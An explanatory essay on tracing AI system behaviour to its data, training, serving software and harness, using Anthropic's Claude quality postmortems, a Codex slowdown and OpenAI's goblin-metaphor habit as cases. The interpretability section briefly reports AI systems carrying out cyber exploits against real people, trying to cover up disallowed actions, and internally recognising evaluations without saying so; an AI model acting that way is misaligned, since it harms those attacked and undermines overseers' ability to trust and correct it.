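# Transparency and traceability in AI systems: tracing a model's behaviour to its data and design choices

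## What it means to trace an AI system's behaviour

Traceability in artificial intelligence is the ability to work back from something a system did to the data, settings, software versions and human decisions that led to it. Engineers want it so they can repair faults at their source, while auditors, regulators and courts need it to establish who was responsible. The idea is old in software engineering, but it is harder to apply to a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, because no programmer writes the rules the model follows. Its behaviour comes from training on examples and from the software and instructions that people put around it.

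### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications on where models' data comes from, cites a public dataset of refined web text with up to 15 trillion tokens and a model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with a trillion weights.

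A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Unlike the fine-tuning examples, the scores don't show the model what to write, so training strengthens whatever scores well, including habits that nobody asked for.

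After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again, so a user's question does not change them. The serving software and hardware run the trained model. They convert the user's text into tokens, carry out the computation, pick each next token from the model's probabilities and deliver the answer. The harness is the product code around this. It includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), memory of earlier conversations, tools such as a search function, and default settings. Hohensinner and colleagues place filters that rewrite incoming prompts or outgoing answers in a grey zone between the model and its surroundings.

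A fault can start in any of these layers. Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its customer-service chatbot starts telling people they have 60.

| Layer | How the chatbot could come to promise 60 days |
|---|---|
| Training data | The fine-tuning examples include old transcripts from a year when the shop did allow 60 days. |
| Training signals | Raters gave higher scores to answers that pleased customers, and generous answers please. |
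| Weights | Someone released the wrong saved version of the model, or compressed the weights to save memory and lost accuracy. |
| Serving software | The software cuts off long inputs, and the refund policy sits in the part that it drops. |
| Harness | An employee edited the system prompt, or the search tool returns last year's policy page. |

The customer and the shop's manager see the same sentence in every case, but the repairs are very different. Restoring a system prompt takes minutes, while correcting a reward signal means training the model again. A wrong guess about which layer caused the fault can also hide it instead of removing it. For example, adding "returns close after 30 days" to the system prompt might fix this one answer but leave the model's tendency to please customers, which could then affect its answers about warranties.

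Sometimes a failure comes partly from how people use a system's output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system where an assistant drafts notes after patient visits and clinicians are supposed to check them. Months later, a cluster of patients is found to have had late follow-up on abnormal test results. The assistant may have left out recommendations or applied a template where it didn't fit, or the clinicians may have grown used to accepting its drafts. To distinguish these causes, investigators need to know the assistant's version and settings, as well as how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits.

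### Who controls which layer

One company rarely controls every layer. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it to others. A downstream developer builds a product on a model that someone else made. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service. In the refund case, a provider trains the general model, a software firm (the downstream developer) turns it into a customer-service product, and the shop deploys that product. One organisation can hold more than one role. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank that licenses a provider's model, fine-tunes it on its own customer-service transcripts and offers the result to mortgage customers, which makes the bank both downstream developer and deployer.

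This division limits where each party can look for a cause. The customer who received the bad advice can see none of the material that might explain it. The shop can perhaps read its own settings and policy pages. The software firm can read the system prompt and whatever it used for fine-tuning, but only the provider can inspect the pretraining data and the reward signal.

The European Union's AI Act also uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". It regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline of October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

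### Transparency, traceability, explainability, interpretability

These four words name different properties, and a system can have one without the others, but writers on AI often use them interchangeably.

Transparency means that people can get the information they need about a system's data, design, operation and use. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, describes it in much the same way and adds that the right information depends on the reader's role. A shopper, a shop and an auditor, for example, need different information.

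Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, settings, versions and decisions led to a given behaviour. Software engineers already had a broader definition. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between things such as requirements, system elements and tests, especially where one came before another. For AI, Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that the account must cover how and why people created the system, as well as how it worked. Colantonio, in the reference entry *Traceability*, defines it as complete and clear documentation of data, processes, artefacts and actors, and divides the work into tracking the origins of everything during development and monitoring the system in use. Documentation is a means to traceability, but a company can have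 plenty of it and still be unable to connect a bad answer to the change that caused it.

Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable reason for a particular output. Interpretability, as most AI researchers use the word, is the study of what happens inside a model when it computes an output. NIST uses the terms differently, applying "explainability" to a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" to what its output means to the user. In NIST's scheme, transparency concerns what happened, explainability how it happened, and interpretability why.

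The refund chatbot shows how a model can be open to inspection, and to some extent interpretable, while nobody outside the provider can trace its behaviour. Suppose the provider releases it as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it and examine its insides. A skilled researcher might find the internal activity that leads to "60 days", but could not tell from that which training documents were responsible. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a model's weights do not by default link back to its training data.

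A provider can also have traceability without transparency. With excellent internal records, it might find the outdated transcripts in an afternoon and tell no one. It might also learn that the wrong answers began with a particular version of the fine-tuning data and stop when it retrains the model without the new transcripts. That is often enough to fix the problem, even if the provider has no idea what changed inside the network.

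Explanations warrant the most suspicion. If a customer asks the chatbot why it promised 60 days, it may reply that company policy allows 60 days. That answer is easy to understand, but it may be unrelated to the actual cause. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) warned that explanations of software risk being "just-so" stories that make something false more believable.

Ojewale and colleagues again use their imaginary bank to show what tracing requires in practice. Its chatbot recommends a mortgage, the customer follows the advice, and the bank's underwriters later judge the product unsuitable for that customer's income and risk profile. The reviewers need to know which fine-tuned version was answering in that channel at that moment, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, for which customers the rollout controls had enabled the new version, who had approved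 the release, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. Little of this information concerns the inside of the model. Even if the reviewers had all of it, a record that a committee approved the release would not establish that the committee was right to approve it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes this point against the older standards, some of which define traceability as if it also explained why each element exists.

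### Three reasons why a system is opaque

When people call an AI system a black box, they may mean that someone is withholding information, that the computation is too complex to follow, or that nobody recorded what they are looking for. Each problem needs a different remedy.

Hohensinner and colleagues write that major developers keep the origins of their data and their training processes secret, for economic and proprietary reasons. Because the information exists, the remedy is to disclose it, which developers can do without publishing it. A provider can show a dataset to an auditor or regulator under a duty of confidence, and it can give the companies that build on its model a model card, a short document stating the model's intended uses, test results and limits. NIST accepts that transparency measures should take account of the need to protect proprietary information.

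Even if every company made its files public, the complexity of AI systems would still make their behaviour hard to trace. A person with all the weights and all the training text could not work out by reading them how a trillion numbers turned a question about returns into "60 days". The remedies are interpretability research and experiments, in which researchers change one thing at a time and observe what the system does.

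Kroll disputes that complexity is a real excuse, arguing that whoever puts a system into use has judged it fit for a purpose, and that outsiders can examine the grounds for that judgement without understanding how it works. Aircraft are also complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. On this view, inscrutability is a choice by the people in control, and policy should make them state their assumptions and tests instead of demanding an explanation of each output. The argument is persuasive when applied to the shop, which chose to let a chatbot answer questions about refunds and can fairly be asked what testing made that seem safe. It is less useful to an engineer who has to find out why the answer changed, because Kroll concedes that learning systems are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, and the shop did not choose how the provider's model works inside.

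Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal mechanisms directly, has become less ambitious and more useful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, long had its interpretability team pursue a full account of neural networks by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate why Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Another is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its behaviour, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems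 without writing its reasoning down.

One of the newer tools translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two copies of a model are trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked the tool's findings by independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model internally represented itself as being under evaluation but did not mention this in its output. Lindsey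 writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic about the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Even if this is right, understanding a neuron does not show which document shaped it.

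Some of the records needed to trace a model's behaviour were never made. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, write that in practice there is no reliable record of when training used a given example or which updates to the weights it influenced. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the operational details that the imaginary bank needs are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and some organisations never capture them at all. Source data also changes after a developer has copied it, and earlier versions can disappear. A developer that trains a model on text written by another company's model also takes on that model's unknown sources, which it cannot disclose.

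The only full remedy is to keep records at the time, including logs of the system as it runs. Experiments can recover part of what is missing, with extra work, but some of it can't be recovered. If the shop's employee typed over the old system prompt without saving a copy, nobody can be certain what instructions the chatbot had on the day of the complaint, even if the shop and the provider are willing to help.

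## Finding which layer caused a fault

When a system that worked last month starts giving worse answers, the first task is to find out whether the weights, the serving software or the harness changed. Timing is a useful clue because weights stay fixed between releases. A fault that comes from training is normally present at release, while one that appears months later probably began with something an engineer deployed around then. The symptoms help much less, because users tend to describe every fault as the model getting worse.

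Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when users complained in this way about Claude. The causes were in the serving software in 2025 and in the harness in 2026. Both times, three faults overlapped and the company took weeks to separate them.

### August and September 2025: the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API (the interface that lets other programs send requests to the model) or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The same weights therefore run on several sets of serving software, which should all give equally good answers. Anthropic's September 2025 engineering report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three bugs that made the quality of answers differ.

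The earliest fault was a routing error. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers, but at first they received only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

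The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered someone, it would probably get their follow-up questions too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was rare on the cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Vertex AI on 16 September, with Bedrock still to come.

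On 25 August, while the routing error was still small, Anthropic misconfigured the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change.

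The compiler bug was much harder to pin down. The serving software normally picks each token at random from the more probable candidates, but when the temperature (which controls randomness) is zero, it should always pick the most probable one. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped this token on TPUs, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns program code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, causing the software to drop it.

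In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method, which was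 slightly less efficient.

### March and April 2026: the harness

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic confirmed that the API was working as before and that only Claude Code and two related products had got worse, so the cause had to be in the code around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in that code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the model's weights had not changed.

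One change was to Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how much Claude reasons in text before it answers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. A dialog box announced the change, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Complaints continued until Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April. On the forum Hacker News, a developer told Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team that they had not known about the new default until the output got much worse, and that they had lost perhaps a day's work to it.

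The caching bug came from an attempt to save users money. On every turn, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for its previous edits remain available. Anthropic caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. On 26 March it shipped a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Their cached text was already gone, so Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn.

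Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why other users reported that their usage limits were running out too fast. Anyone sorting complaints by symptom would have treated these as separate problems. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It called idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the postmortem, had 11 of them open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

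On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and used ablations, removing individual lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The new model's weights could not be the cause, since the older model's score had also dropped. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

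| Fault | Layer | Introduced | Fixed or undone | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Serving software | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with rollout continuing after that | 30 days |
| Output corruption | Serving software | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler bug | Serving software | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 days |
| Lower default effort | Harness | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
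| Caching bug | Harness | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limit in system prompt | Harness | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code stores transcripts of its sessions on the user's computer, so customers had their own evidence. In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's public GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that her team had mined months of logs and found that complex engineering work had got worse from February. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis.

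Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files. Its most useful measure, the number of files Claude read for each file it edited, fell from 6.6 in the two weeks from 30 January to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Both measures come from simple counts that don't require anyone to judge the quality of the code. Vanik also wrote a script to catch phrases such as "should I continue?", which fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This figure is less convincing because he had added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script was bound to fit the bad period best.

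Vanik concluded that Claude was thinking less, and linked the decline to a change in early March that removed its thinking from the transcripts. Cherny replied that this change only hid the thinking. Vanik had used Claude to write the analysis, and Cherny suggested that Claude had mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking. But Cherny accepted that two other changes might have shortened Claude's thinking. One was the lower effort default. The other was adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and which became the default on 9 February.

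The timing of the decline fits adaptive thinking better than it fits the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Much of the decline came before any of those changes, with Vanik's ratio of reads to edits falling from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. But adaptive thinking arrived together with Opus 4.6, so anyone who moved to the new model got new weights and a new thinking mode at once. Vanik also changed how he worked in early March, going from at most three sessions at a time to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. His logs date the decline well, but they are not enough to separate these causes.

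Later in the same discussion, Cherny read five transcripts that a user had submitted as feedback. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the default effort setting as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user found that this helped enormously, but another still got poor results. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the causes in its postmortem.

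### Why the faults took weeks to find

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of AI failures that trigger no alarm, puts the average time to detect a provider's unannounced change at 24 hours to weeks. In Anthropic's two cases, the search was slow even though the provider itself was doing it.

The faults were hard to trace partly because they overlapped. Each affected different models, platforms or users at different times, so each one left many complaints unexplained. Fixing one fault did not end the complaints. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April 2026, the caching bug remained active for another three days, which would have made the first fix look like a failure.

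Anthropic's tests also missed the problems. In 2025 it relied on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. It also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token breaks a line of code, for example, Claude may see the error message and repair the line, so the task still counts as a pass even though the session was slow and messy for the user. In 2026 the tests were too narrow to catch the damage from the system-prompt line. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality by tracking defects, security problems and completed tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers one prompt line on one evaluation, but it suggests that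 measuring real work can reveal harm that a test suite misses.

Many of Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, rather than the one its customers used. An internal experiment with message queues also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. OpenAI had faced similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users until the investigation was over.

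Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Negative reports spiked on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately link the two because the change looked routine. A chart of daily complaints with every deployment marked on it would at least have given engineers reason to suspect that change.

Privacy was a further obstacle, because Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. These limits protect customers, who may have pasted in medical details or company secrets, but they also mean that engineers often can't read the exchange that went wrong. Users usually give consent by pressing a feedback button, which lets staff read that conversation. This is why Cherny could read the five transcripts. But people who send feedback are not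 a random sample, and they are more likely to report a Thai word in an English answer than a slightly worse plan for a piece of software. Engineers can learn a good deal without reading any text if the system records technical details such as which server handled each request, but they still need some sign of which answers were bad.

Users outside the company could not tell an accident from a deliberate change. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, and Nolan reported that the company's early replies had implied nothing was wrong. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it does not intentionally degrade its models, but it has made at least one deliberate change that users could not see. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee admitted the company had applied hidden safeguards to some research on language models in the first two days after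 the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic soon reversed the policy (Dent, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, 2026).

### How many requests it takes to see a small fault

A made-up example shows why a fault that affects 0.8% of requests can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose that a working system passes 80% of requests on some automatic check, and that the fault cuts this to 50% for the requests it touches. (The 0.8% is Anthropic's figure for the routing error, but the pass rates are invented.) An engineer compares a group of requests from before the fault with a group from after it. The number needed in each group is roughly

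n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here n is the number of requests per group, p₁ is the true pass rate in the healthy group, p₂ is the true pass rate in the other group, and d is the difference, p₁ − p₂. The terms p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) measure how much a single pass-or-fail result varies by chance. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size d (the power). Because d is squared, a drop half as large takes about four times as many requests to detect.

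The fault lowers the pass rate by 30 percentage points on the requests it affects. When it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.24 points. At 16%, the peak of the routing error, it falls by 4.8 points. If the log records which pool of servers handled each request, the engineer can compare the pools and see the full 30-point difference.

| Comparison | p₁ | p₂ | d | Requests per group |
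|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% affected | 0.80 | 0.7976 | 0.0024 | about 437,500 |
| All requests, 16% affected | 0.80 | 0.752 | 0.048 | about 1,200 |
| Right server pool against wrong pool | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | about 36 |

A benchmark of 1,000 tasks would not show the fault at its early level. At a pass rate of 80%, chance can move the score by up to about 2.5 points in either direction, ten times the drop the engineer is looking for. The fault is much harder to detect when the model recovers from most of its mistakes. If the fault lowered the pass rate of affected requests only from 80% to 75%, detecting it in the overall figures would require nearly 16 million requests per group, compared with about 1,100 per pool.

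The figure of 36 is somewhat optimistic. When only 0.8% of traffic goes to the wrong pool, an engineer has to check about 4,500 logged requests to find 36 that went there. An engineer who doesn't yet suspect the server pool will also test other fields in the log, and should expect one false alarm for every 20 harmless fields tested at the 5% level. Testing each field at the 0.25% level deals with this but requires about 68 requests per pool. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but with sticky routing many of the bad answers come from the same few users. Even with generous allowances for these problems, recording one field in the log makes the fault much easier to find.

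### The order of checks

Suppose the software firm behind the refund chatbot hears that the chatbot has started promising 60 days instead of 30. The firm should begin by pinning versions, which means recording and fixing the model version, the harness release, the system prompt, the tools and every setting, including those left at their defaults. Otherwise the system may change again during the investigation. Old release notes can suggest possible causes. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code, for example, lists changes by version. The firm should also check what is actually running. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found the length limits still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

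A customer usually can't keep the provider's serving software on a fixed version, and the name Sonnet 4 stayed the same throughout the routing error. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 public model endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes.

Next, the firm replays the request that went wrong. Since the model picks its tokens partly at random, one good answer proves little, so the firm should send the question many times and count how often "60 days" comes back. The replay has to reproduce the circumstances as well as the words. Replaying only the last message of a forgetful Claude Code session would have missed the caching bug, which occurred only after an hour's pause earlier in the session. Comparing the exact input the model receives across versions also helps. OpenAI's engineers did this for Codex across several months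 of API versions and found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which they concluded were harmless.

If the fault recurs on replay, the firm can vary one layer at a time, starting with whatever is easiest to change. It might restore last month's system prompt, then switch off the search tool that fetches the policy page, then send the same prompt straight to the API. If the wrong answer disappears after one of these changes, the cause is probably in the harness. If it doesn't, the firm can try the same model on another cloud platform, which tests the serving software, and then try an earlier version of the model. If the fault appears wherever the same weights are used, it probably comes from training, which requires different methods to investigate.

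If two layers change at once, a tester can't tell from the comparison which one caused a fault. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, therefore rates changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update. Anthropic did this on 16 April 2026, and later separated the two effects by testing the length limit, a line in the prompt, with both the old model and the new one. Varying one thing at a time can still miss faults that need two causes. Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an otherwise empty prompt might have shown no effect.

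Some faults, like the compiler bug, are too rare or erratic to replay. For these, the firm or its provider has to group logged requests by server pool, hardware, software version or effort setting and look for a group with an unusual failure rate. OpenAI's Codex team linked user feedback to the hardware that had handled each conversation, and modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. Both this analysis and separate tests on each type of hardware pointed to slight problems with some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. The separate tests were important because groups can differ for reasons other than a fault. For instance, a pool of servers that handles very long documents may fail more often because its requests are harder.

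Comparing by log field works only if the log contains the relevant field. Tibo reported at the end of October 2025 that the Codex team had found no single large cause for the complaints, only a number of smaller ones. The team had missed a fault introduced on 1 October, when a new release of Codex began deleting certain environment variables, settings that tell programs where to find the libraries they need. Codex deleted them before most of its logging had started, and without a warning. As a result, some users' calculations fell back to much slower methods, but those users could see only that Codex felt slow. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, describes finding the cause by having Codex print the variables from inside its own tool calls, where they were empty. In one test, restoring the variables cut the time for a calculation from 2.71 seconds to 0.24 seconds. OpenAI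 merged the fix on 9 January 2026, 100 days after the faulty release.

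## Tracing a habit to a training signal

Faults that come from training are hard to trace because training adjusts the whole network in small steps and leaves no record of how any particular habit arose. One of the fullest public investigations of such a fault concerns a trivial habit of OpenAI's models, which from GPT-5.1 onwards kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to a reward meant for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

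### From a word count to a reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after its use almost triples, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

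GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later. This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting the goblins, and many had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting added a system prompt telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives their relative rates:

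- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- All other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI took this as evidence against a broad internet trend, which should have spread the word more evenly. But the ratio doesn't show whether the habit came from the prompt or from training. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and says that the world's strangeness must be enjoyed, which might lead any model to mention goblins. The ratio also doesn't explain the third of mentions that came from conversations without that prompt.

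Mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that had neither. Comparing within a task matters because a request for a fairy tale will produce more goblins than one for a tax calculation, and may also get different scores. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

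A reward with no bias for or against goblins would score outputs that mention them higher in about half the datasets. How surprising 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21 (16 out of 21), and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence about a reward someone already suspected, but weaker evidence about one that was noticed because it stood out from a large collection. With hundreds of datasets, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The percentage also does not show how much higher the scores were.

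The comparison also doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself caused the higher score. Answers containing it were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test this without training anything by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The result would make little difference to the repair, because reinforcement learning also strengthens words that contributed nothing to the score.

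### How the goblins got out of the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in responses without the prompt. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a made-up example, if mentions with the prompt rose from 780 to 1,560 per 100,000 responses, mentions without it might have risen from 10 to 20.

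This could happen if training had made the model more likely to mention goblins in general and the Nerdy prompt multiplied that tendency. It could also happen if something else in training, such as a batch of whimsical text, had raised both rates at once. OpenAI is suitably careful in saying that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from Nerdy training.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If training rewards a playful style, some of the high-scoring answers will mention goblins, and the model will learn to mention them more often. Some of those answers then become fine-tuning data, perhaps for the next model, which learns to mention goblins even where playfulness was never rewarded.

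Copying alone would not make the habit grow. Suppose a model wrote a fraction f of the next model's fine-tuning examples, and people wrote the rest with almost no mention of goblins. Suppose also that goblins are s times as common in the model's answers chosen for reuse as in its answers generally. If the next model reproduces the frequencies in its data, its goblin rate is f × s times the old one. If the model wrote half the examples and the selection doesn't favour goblins (f = 0.5, s = 1), the rate halves each round. If the selection makes goblins three times as common (f = 0.5, s = 3), the rate grows by half each round and is more than three times as high after three rounds. Real training is messier, but this calculation shows why it made sense for OpenAI to remove the reward as well as clean the data.

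A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the data contained material for the loop, but not that earlier models wrote those examples or that the examples caused the increase. To establish that, OpenAI would need a record of which model generated which data.

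OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about two thirds, and OpenAI's chart does show a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it. It mentioned goblins at a higher rate than GPT-5.4, even though it launched without a Nerdy setting.

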